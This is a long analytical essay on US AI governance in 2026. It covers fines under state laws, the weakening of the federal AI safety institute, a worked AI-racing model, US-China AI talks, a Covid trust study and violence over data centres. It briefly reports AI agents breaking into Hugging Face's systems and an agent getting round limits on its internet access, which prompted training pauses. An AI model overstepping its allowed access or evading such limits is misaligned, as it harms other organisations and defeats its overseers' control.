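The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the European maximum would be $600 million, while New York's higher fine would be 0.015 per cent of sales. A company that hoped to gain even a few days on a rival by skipping a report could afford the New York fine.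 Breaking the accord, which Trump called morally binding, carries no fine.

State laws can still hurt a company in other ways. They require it to publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can take it to court for making a false statement about its compliance with that framework. A lawsuit also forces the company to make documents public, which may worry it more than the fine.

Institutional decline affects penalties mainly through enforcement, since a developer with political favour can face almost no chance of a fine. Michael Garcia, a policy official at the federal cybersecurity agency CISA until June, told the reporters Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. This is one former official's account, but if he is right, even a federal law with large fines would do little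 to deter developers.

The Commerce Department's record on chips suggests a similar problem. The department keeps a list of foreign firms that may not buy the most advanced American chips, and it added no firms for more than a year after 9 October 2025. The last gap that long was in 2008. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former employee recalls that enforcement officers found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their directors did nothing. The four former officials spoke to CBS News anonymously, but the gap in the list is public record.

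### Whether the rule will last

Biden's requirement that AI developers report to the government lasted less than fifteen months. It rested on an executive order, which the next president can revoke with a signature. A company that had put off complying would have saved money, and other companies will probably remember this when a later president issues another order.

Policy also reversed without an election. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary regime in which the government would examine frontier models before release. Less than four months later he endorsed "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls an apparent move in the other direction. CAISI has no founding statute to protect it from such reversals. Obernolte's bill, which a House committee approved unanimously, would give it one but has not become law. A binding federal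 law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Wiblin doubts that even the new Congress could reach two-thirds.

State statutes are harder to undo. A new governor cannot repeal one alone, and New York is hiring people to enforce its law. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the unit that the state's attorney general set up in November to lead enforcement. The firm considers the laws of New York, California and Illinois together to be a national standard in practice for reporting incidents. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company is based, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

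Congress could override all three. A draft federal bill that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan contained a clause to replace state AI laws, and most Democrats thought it too broad. So far, the states have offset part of the federal retreat, as a federal system should allow. But they can't replace what only the federal government can offer, such as access to classified intelligence on threats and the power to restrict exports.

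### Decline, or something else?

Three other explanations fit much of this record. The first is that a government may keep oversight light because it thinks that is the better policy. When Trump was asked in September whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, he said he was not and that his worry was failing to "win AI". California also chose a narrow law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends it on the grounds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and ties rules to demonstrated risks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency rules suit a technology that changes faster than detailed requirements can. An elected government is entitled to choose light oversight, and that choice is not a sign of institutional decline even if it later proves mistaken.

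Companies also lobby against regulation, as industries have done under strong governments as well as weak ones. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after pressure from the technology industry. But companies sometimes lobby for more oversight. OpenAI, for example, has asked for both a stricter SB 53 and more money for CAISI.

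Another possible reason officials learned late is that AI is new. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman who sits on several AI and cybersecurity subcommittees, told Sanger and Volz that the speed of change made it hard for lawmakers to keep up. In GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer said that AI governance was almost entirely absent and that political leaders lacked the expertise to provide it. He overstated the absence, because the EU's powers had taken effect four weeks earlier and SB 53 had been in force since January. But even with those powers, Brussels learned of incidents from the newspapers, which is good evidence for the novelty explanation. If institutional decline were the main reason officials learned late, regulators in places with sounder institutions should have learned noticeably earlier.

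Policy choice is harder to separate from institutional decline, because one can cause the other. A government can choose light regulation without stopping its own scientists from publishing or making CAISI's staff answer to the White House. Those steps remove ways for others to discover that the policy is failing, so they count as a loss of checks even if the policy itself is legitimate.

Evidence from areas where the administration wants a strong agency would help distinguish incapacity from choice. If the administration fails there too, choice cannot be the reason. CISA is the closest case. The administration published an ambitious strategy for it in October, yet the agency has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA* reports that Trump's first nominee withdrew after waiting more than a year. That looks more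 like incapacity than policy, although the vacancy does not show that the agency's work has suffered.

CAISI's internal records would be better evidence. They could show how many models it tested each year, how many specialists left, and how often a finding changed a release. A fall in testing on the same budget would point to lost capacity. If testing held steady but nobody acted on the results, the cause would more likely be officials' own choice or lobbying. Logs of who spoke to whom before each decision could help to tell those two apart. Transformer's sources report that testing has continued, which for now favours the view that officials are ignoring CAISI's expertise more than losing it.

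More money would also be a test. Congress could give CAISI $100 million and a secure legal footing, with a president who wanted it to succeed. The agency should then recover within a year or two if only policy had been holding it back, but it might struggle to the point of leaving advertised jobs unfilled if it had lost its reputation as a place to do independent work.

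## Does instability make companies and states race harder?

An agency like CAISI matters most when a developer has a reason to cut corners, which is usually competition with a rival. Racing means cutting safety work to reach a capability first. It makes developers more likely to build a dangerous system and, because testing is part of the work they cut, less likely to detect the danger.

Companies and governments compete over AI in stable times too. Instability adds to the danger only if it makes them cut more safety work than they otherwise would. A simple model of a race shows where that could happen.

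### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

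A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to be careful, but every precaution it takes makes it easier to overtake. If it chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

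- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To win from D behind, it has to choose a safety level slightly below s − D. Its AI then works with about that probability, so it can expect about s − D.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e without being undercut, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams that know one another's capabilities.

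For example, with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.3 by letting it win and almost 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. At 0.4, the follower can expect 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by undercutting, and the leader wins with a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

The table shows the risk of disaster for three sizes of lead and three levels of enmity, when the leader is as careful as it can be without losing the race.

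| Leader's lead (D) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |

Only the ratio of D to e matters, so halving the lead does as much harm as doubling the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the lead is not fixed in advance. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and an upper limit, μ. If μ is no greater than e, the average risk for n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk rises from 67 per cent for two teams to 83 per cent for five, because the lead is usually smaller when more teams compete. A higher μ lowers the risk because skill then matters more and cutting corners matters less.

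Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the 67 per cent for two teams falls to 50 per cent if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This complicates the case for oversight, since a rule that makes developers publish what their systems can do also lets rivals see how close the race is. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid the problem. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

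### Where instability enters

Political trouble could raise e, because a ruler who fears losing office, or who has told voters that a foreign victory in AI would ruin the country, has more to lose by coming second.

In the two-team race, though, the follower's e matters and the leader's does not, because the leader's safety is limited by how much the follower would gain by undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, which hides this difference. If the United States is ahead, Chinese fear of an American victory forces American developers to be less careful, while American hostility towards China does not by itself have that effect. American politics can increase Chinese fear, but the argument then depends on this extra step.

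Instability can also change the lead, and the effect depends on which country is unstable. Turmoil in the leading country might shrink its lead by driving away foreign researchers or delaying new power plants. With e at 0.5, a fall in the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. If the same turmoil struck the follower's country and widened the lead to 0.3, the risk would fall to 40 per cent. So in this model, instability can make a race either more or less dangerous. If the race is between two American companies, trouble that slows both equally leaves the lead, and therefore the risk, unchanged.

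The third way instability could affect the race is through enforcement, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Suppose a regulator forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.5. A follower 0.2 behind in capability could not then overtake a leader that chose 0.7, however much the follower minded losing. With e at 0.5, the disaster risk would fall from 60 to 30 per cent.

A safety rule has to bind the developer that is behind, since that developer is the one tempted to undercut the leader on safety. An American regulator can enforce such a rule on both OpenAI and Anthropic, but in a race between the United States and China, the Chinese government would have to enforce it too. American institutional decline should therefore worsen the race among American companies more than the race between the two countries.

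Contracts could slow a race too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to a proposal that firms promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. A firm that expects to benefit from a rival's success cares less about losing, so its e is lower. But the promise only helps if courts would enforce it years later against a company that had just become extremely rich.

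### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what happens next. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this and list unequal enmity and uncertainty about capabilities as other possible refinements.

Other simplifications may matter more. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work improves the product, because customers don't want an agent that attacks other companies' servers. The first team to finish also takes everything in the model, whereas several AI companies earn large revenues at once. These two simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on how dangerous the technology is, but a team that thinks a disaster is very unlikely will skip precautions even if it has no enmity towards anyone.

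Everyone in the model also has to race, and letting them opt out can reverse the effect of enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

That could happen in the two-team race if the teams also had the option to stop. With D at 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 from racing and the follower 0.2. If both value a world without such AI at 0.5, both would do better to stop. With e at 0.25, the leader expects 0.8 and the follower 0.6, so both would rather race. Greater enmity makes the race deadlier, which makes a moratorium more attractive.

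Each side would have to be able to check that the other was keeping to the moratorium. If one team stopped and the other secretly carried on, the second would have no competition, so it could take every precaution and expect the full value of 1. On this view, instability that increased hostility could push rivals towards an agreement, provided that it did not also destroy their ability to verify one.

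### Tension between states

In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, the researcher Stephen Clare describes three ways conflict between the most powerful countries could threaten humanity's long-term future.

1. International tension makes other dangers worse, including the danger from AI, even if no war breaks out.
2. A war causes an existential catastrophe directly.
3. A war reshapes international institutions and the balance of power, with effects that last for generations. (In another version of the third route, humanity survives the war but is too weak to withstand the next disaster.)

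The second and third routes both require a war between great powers, which Clare treats as a serious possibility, and the second need not involve misaligned AI. The first route requires only hostility, which raises the risk partly by speeding up the development of dangerous technology, as in the race already described, and partly by preventing cooperation.

Clare's examples of territorial disputes damaging cooperation on shared threats come from fields other than AI. In 2022 China withdrew from climate talks with the United States to protest what it saw as American aggression over Taiwan. That year Russian diplomats also reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had soured its relations with the West.

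For AI, the equivalent losses would be shared safety research, common tests, warnings about incidents and any agreed limit on the most dangerous systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that it would encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. This is compatible with the model's finding that teams' ignorance of one another's strength makes a race safer, because the public debate is about how dangerous the technology is.

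The same paper suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. In the two-team race, even a mild enmity of 0.25 produces a 20 per cent risk when the lead is 0.2.

Clare's first route, however, starts with tension between countries, so domestic instability can act through it only by making foreign relations worse. Both that link and the racing model can be compared with what companies and governments did in 2026.

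### What the companies did

In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's prediction, since a team with a small lead could lose it by being careful.

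Commercial rivalry explains the change well enough. A law requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would have spared Anthropic the choice. The United States had no such law, but it had none under Biden either, so its absence is not a sign of decline.

The developers' pauses later in the year fit the model less well. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

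No law required the companies to pause, and they lost time in a close race by doing so. That counts against the idea that competing companies always put speed ahead of caution. But the companies stopped after things had gone wrong, and the summer pauses lasted only weeks. Two of the main rivals also slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. The companies had commercial reasons to stop as well, because a company whose agents break into other firms' systems may lose customers and face lawsuits. Domestic instability does not help explain the pauses.

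On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier": outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis all supported a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one.

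One would expect companies in a race to behave this way. Anthropic took the easy step alone but made the harder one, slowing down, depend on its rivals. A sceptic could reply that supporting a slowdown that may never happen requires no sacrifice, and that the pauses are better evidence of what the companies would give up. Both readings are consistent with ordinary commercial rivalry.

The call for coordination gave the government a chance to step in. Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and somebody has to check that each of them keeps its word. The government could have set a minimum standard for all of them and checked that they met it.

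### Trump's refusal to brake

Trump answered the next day. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he accepted that some regulation might be needed but didn't say what kind. He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that "won't happen". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

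Trump's doubt about the dangers explains that last remark better than rivalry alone, though the remark does sound like high enmity. In the model, a leader that takes the danger seriously uses its lead to improve safety, but Trump wanted to keep the lead. If he believed that the disasters would not happen, slowing down would have seemed to him like giving up the lead for no benefit.

Domestic politics may have contributed to the doubt. A few days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning that AI could get out of control and end the world. Romoser and colleagues report that the White House AI adviser David Sacks and others claimed Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that Republicans see as hostile to the industry. Coxon said he had acted on his own. If officials judge a warning by its supporters' apparent party, a government can refuse to slow down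 for reasons unrelated to China.

There is little evidence that partisan suspicion decided Trump's position on AI curbs. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) describes AI as a major election issue that concerned voters of both parties, at least when it came to building data centres in small towns. Partisan suspicion is also different from instability. A president of a calm, well-run country could have held the same views about China and AI, and would probably have taken the same position.

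### The talks with China

Checks on the American president weakened sharply in 2025, but relations with China mostly improved in 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if domestic decline makes foreign relations worse. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before the Washington meeting. At that meeting, the leaders agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI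 dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the dialogue could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control.

None of this committed either country to slow down. Before the meeting, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

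The results since then are modest. By the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two governments had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That limits how armed forces use AI but not how companies train it. Press accounts of the meeting mention talks between the leaders but no separate session of the dialogue.

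Trump's own position was unclear. On the day of the meeting he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports. That same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules*. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed between two countries but not rules for the whole world, though he did not describe any rule he would accept.

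Even a simple hotline between the US and China could help after an AI incident, though it would do little to slow the race that makes such incidents more likely, except by building some trust. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor in the same article, points out that a hotline's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

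The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, who thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The extra room for talks matches the effect of a larger D in the model, applied to diplomacy. If Chan is right, an American government that felt its lead slipping would probably be less willing to talk.

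Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using these chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. In the model, such restrictions lower the disaster risk by widening the American lead, but they may also raise it by making China mind losing more. If they raised D from 0.2 to 0.3 and e from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would stay at 60 per cent.

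These restrictions are the clearest case where domestic politics may have made the rivalry worse. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing attribute them to newly exposed divisions within the Trump administration. The restrictions followed a scandal in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. But Bessent played down his differences with the commerce secretary, and disagreements between departments are normal in any government. The restrictions also closed a loophole in existing US controls, so a united administration might well have imposed them a little earlier or later.

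### How long an agreement would last

The timing also favours ordinary rivalry as the main explanation for racing. Microsoft released its threatening chatbot in 2023 to win search traffic from Google, when the American democracy rating had partly recovered from its earlier fall. If instability were the main cause of racing, developers should have been more careful in 2023 than in 2026, but they stopped training runs and asked for a coordinated slowdown in 2026. Their systems were also far more dangerous by then, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect from instability.

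Instability more plausibly affects how long promises last. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." but Trump has two years left in office. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. In the same article, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against letting domestic politics obstruct the relationship.

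A government that expects a rival's promise to lapse has a reason to keep racing quietly in the meantime. Chinese officials have reason to expect this of the United States, because Biden's reporting rule and Trump's own plan for testing models before release were both short-lived. Policy changes after ordinary elections would create some of the same doubt, so instability accounts only for the doubt caused by sudden reversals and by agreements that depend on two leaders' friendship.

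Weak checks can also make an agreement easier to reach. A president whom Congress seldom restrains needs fewer people's consent to open talks with a rival, which may be one reason the 2026 talks happened. The same weak checks will also make it easier for his successor to end them.

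## Do distrust and political violence weaken the response to a warning?

A single president may be able to open talks with a rival, but responding to a warning incident takes many more people. The response has four stages, and distrust, polarisation or violence can interfere with each.

1. People believe the warning. Those who think that officials or companies lie may dismiss it, and in a polarised country people may judge it by the party of whoever gives it.
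2. They agree on what to do. Polarisation probably does the most harm here, because a party that doesn't want its opponents to succeed can block a measure that its own voters favour. Threats can also frighten officials into putting off a decision.
3. People and companies comply. Anyone who distrusts the government, or who expects others to cheat, has less reason to accept the cost.
4. Countries act together. Each government has to believe that the others' promises will last, and upheaval in one country gives the rest a reason to doubt it. An American treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate, so polarisation can stop a response at this stage too.

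The response to the break-ins of summer 2026 stalled early because of disbelief at the top of the government. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, but Trump dismissed the dangers and his administration settled for a voluntary accord. Public distrust would matter more at the third stage, compliance, which American AI policy has barely reached, so the best evidence about it comes from another field.

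### Trust and Covid infections in 177 countries

Slowing a virus depends on what millions of people do. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021 to see which conditions were associated with better outcomes.

They first estimated how many people in each country had caught the virus and what share of those infected had died. They then adjusted both figures for conditions mostly outside a government's control. They adjusted infections for the seasons, altitude, population density, income per head and likely earlier exposure to related viruses, and the death rate for factors including age, body weight and smoking.

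Bollyky and colleagues then compared the adjusted figures with 28 indicators, one at a time, including pandemic preparedness, hospital beds, corruption, democracy and trust. With so many comparisons, some links would appear by luck, so they counted only results that chance alone would produce less than 0.18 per cent of the time (5 per cent divided by 28). Finally, they tested whether trust and corruption were associated with vaccination rates and with how much people reduced their movements, estimated from smartphone data.

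Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, and so did countries where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted". Less corruption was also linked to fewer infections, but more weakly. The two main preparedness scores, the Global Health Security Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful link with infections or deaths. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low on preparedness but had low rates of both.

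The table shows how much of the difference between countries each kind of trust accounted for. It also shows how many infections the world might have avoided if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming trust was the cause.

| Kind of trust | Share of variation in infections | Estimated fall in global infections (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| In government | 7.4% | 12.9% (5.7 to 17.8%) |
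| In other people | 16.5% | 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4%) |

About a quarter of the countries measured have more trust than Denmark, so it is not an extreme case. But even with trust included, about 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

Neither kind of trust had a significant link with the share of infected people who died. This makes sense if trust works through behaviour, because how the public behaves affects who gets infected, but survival depends more on age and medical care.

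In the study, ratings of electoral democracy, government effectiveness and state fragility had no significant link with Covid infections or deaths, though they may have had effects too small to pass such a strict test. This gives little support to the idea that every kind of institutional decline is dangerous. If Covid is a guide, a fall in trust is more worrying than a fall in a country's democracy rating.

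### Did trust cause the difference?

Bollyky and colleagues caution that they did not design their study to show causes. It compares whole countries, so it can't show that the trusting people in a country were the ones who avoided infection. They also tested each indicator separately, so corruption or inequality, which often occur alongside low trust in other people, could be a confounder. Corruption is the more likely one, because inequality had no significant link with infections when tested alone.

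Reverse causation is possible because some people answered the trust surveys, which ran from 2017 to 2021, after the pandemic had begun. Their government might have earned their trust by handling the virus well.

It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. In richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, both kinds of trust were associated with higher vaccination rates. But trust was already associated with fewer infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were available, so vaccination can't be the whole explanation. Bollyky and colleagues link reduced movement only to low corruption, not to trust. Trusting people may have worn masks more or stayed at home when ill, but the study does not establish this.

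Evidence from other epidemics makes a causal effect more plausible. Bollyky and colleagues cite surveys during Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in which people who trusted the government were more likely to keep their distance and accept vaccines. Surveys in three European countries during the 2009 flu pandemic found a similar pattern.

Preparedness may have helped more than the comparison by Bollyky and colleagues suggests. In a later study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more completely, which can make them look worse than countries that miss most of their cases. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, partly by using the number of deaths above normal,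 but such corrections are hardest where records are poorest. Ledesma and colleagues did not test trust, so their study neither supports nor weakens the finding about trust.

The same problem would affect any comparison of countries' AI incidents. A country that required thorough reporting would seem to have more dangerous AI than one that required none.

### How far the Covid evidence applies to AI

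Before an AI system is released, only a few thousand employees at a few companies have to comply with a safety rule. Regulators can inspect those companies and take them to court, so public trust matters much less than it did for Covid. Trust would matter more after a system had escaped, because officials might have to ask millions of people to disconnect devices, install updates or go without services they rely on. People who thought the emergency was invented might refuse.

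Trust in other people has a closer parallel among AI developers. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that people take precautions more readily when they expect others to do the same. Anthropic likewise made slowing down depend on what its rivals do. But companies can use contracts and auditors as substitutes for trust, which neighbours in a pandemic can't.

Governments can also win trust during a crisis. Liberia's government trained pastors, imams and youth leaders to visit households every day and look for Ebola patients. During Covid, some already distrusted governments had politicians rather than health experts explain the risks, which Bollyky and colleagues think may have reduced compliance. The American government made a similar choice about AI when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which left the public to hear about the dangers mostly from politicians and companies that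 sell AI.

### Attacks and threats

Early on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, and the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reports that the police had made no arrest by late October.

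Four days after the shooting, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff he meant to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he carried a document calling for the murder of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a court appearance in July, so his motives may be less purely political than the document suggests.

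Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reports that a few days after the petrol bomb, a passenger in a passing car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's home. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, examined the attacks on Gibson and on Altman's gate, in which nobody died. According to Exame, the Center classed both as terrorism but found neither a link between the attackers nor a coordinated campaign.

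Threats are much more common than attacks. CNN examined more than 100 police reports from the past year about data centres. According to Ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, about 70 of them concerned alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks. Few led to violence, but they took up hundreds of hours of police time. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* reports that thousands of workers had to leave a building site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, in April after somebody found a bomb threat in a portable toilet, and that the same thing happened a month later.

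The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit and credible threats remain a small part of the online hostility to data centres it tracks. Police also do not always know why somebody made a threat. Iran did more physical damage to data centres than these American attackers did. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf that damaged buildings and cut their power. Those were acts of war, so they aren't evidence about political violence within the United States.

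### What the violence has changed

In August the town of Salix, Iowa, which has about 300 people, postponed a vote on pausing data centre construction by a week after Facebook posts threatened its entire government. The council then rejected the pause by three votes to two. It would be conjecture to say that the threats changed anyone's vote.

Officials can face threats whichever way they vote. The council in Marshall, Michigan, approved a one-year pause on data centres on 3 August, and ten days later police warned its members of a credible death threat. Police didn't know whether the sender supported or opposed data centres. *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* (Tom's Hardware) describes this threat and reports that councils have been closing their meetings to public comment. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported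 threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that police have arrested residents at other meetings.

The effects at the AI companies so far concern security and public relations. Five days after the petrol bomb, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that technology executives are reconsidering their personal security and how they talk about their products.

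An executive who fears attack might say less about what a model can do, and a company might restrict visits by outside researchers. Either would make warnings rarer and harder to check. But the idea that threats have already made companies more secretive about safety is conjecture. The companies disclosed several serious incidents between July and September, after the attacks, which is some evidence against it.

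Violence could also discredit peaceful critics, and some commentators have tried to use it that way. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that mainstream talk of AI safety can feed extremism once people strip it of nuance. Its example weakens the case against the critics, because the suspect's document quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Any blame for warning of disaster would also fall on AI company leaders, who have issued some of the best-known warnings.

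The suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had only a slight link to organised campaigners. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. A moderator had warned him about one of them. The group condemned the attack, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports. Altman asked for calmer language but called much of the criticism of his industry "quite valid", according to The Indian Express's *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*.

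Five months after the attacks, Altman supported a coordinated slowdown, so if the attacks discredited the critics, the effect was too weak to stop their ideas from spreading. Support for a slowdown might have grown faster without the violence, but there is no way to check.

*Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that campaigns against a technology have tended to turn violent when people saw a concrete harm and thought they had no legitimate way left to object. Treating opponents of AI as a security threat would therefore make violence more likely. In Troy, Illinois, for example, police arrested a man who had written on Facebook that people should start shooting those involved in a data centre project. He said they had taken his words out of context and complained that the mayor and council weren't listening. If a council responded to threats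 by ending public comment, other residents would have reason to make the same complaint.

This theory is based on historical comparisons, and *Beyond Misuse* does not test it against a representative set of cases. If it is right, distrust and violence can make each other worse at the second stage of a response, when people have to agree on what to do.

### Distrust as a demand for rules

Distrust could also help, because people who distrust AI companies may want the government to control them, even if they distrust the government too, as most Americans do. Support for AI rules is high in both parties. Wiblin, who favours strict rules, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think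 it is too slow.

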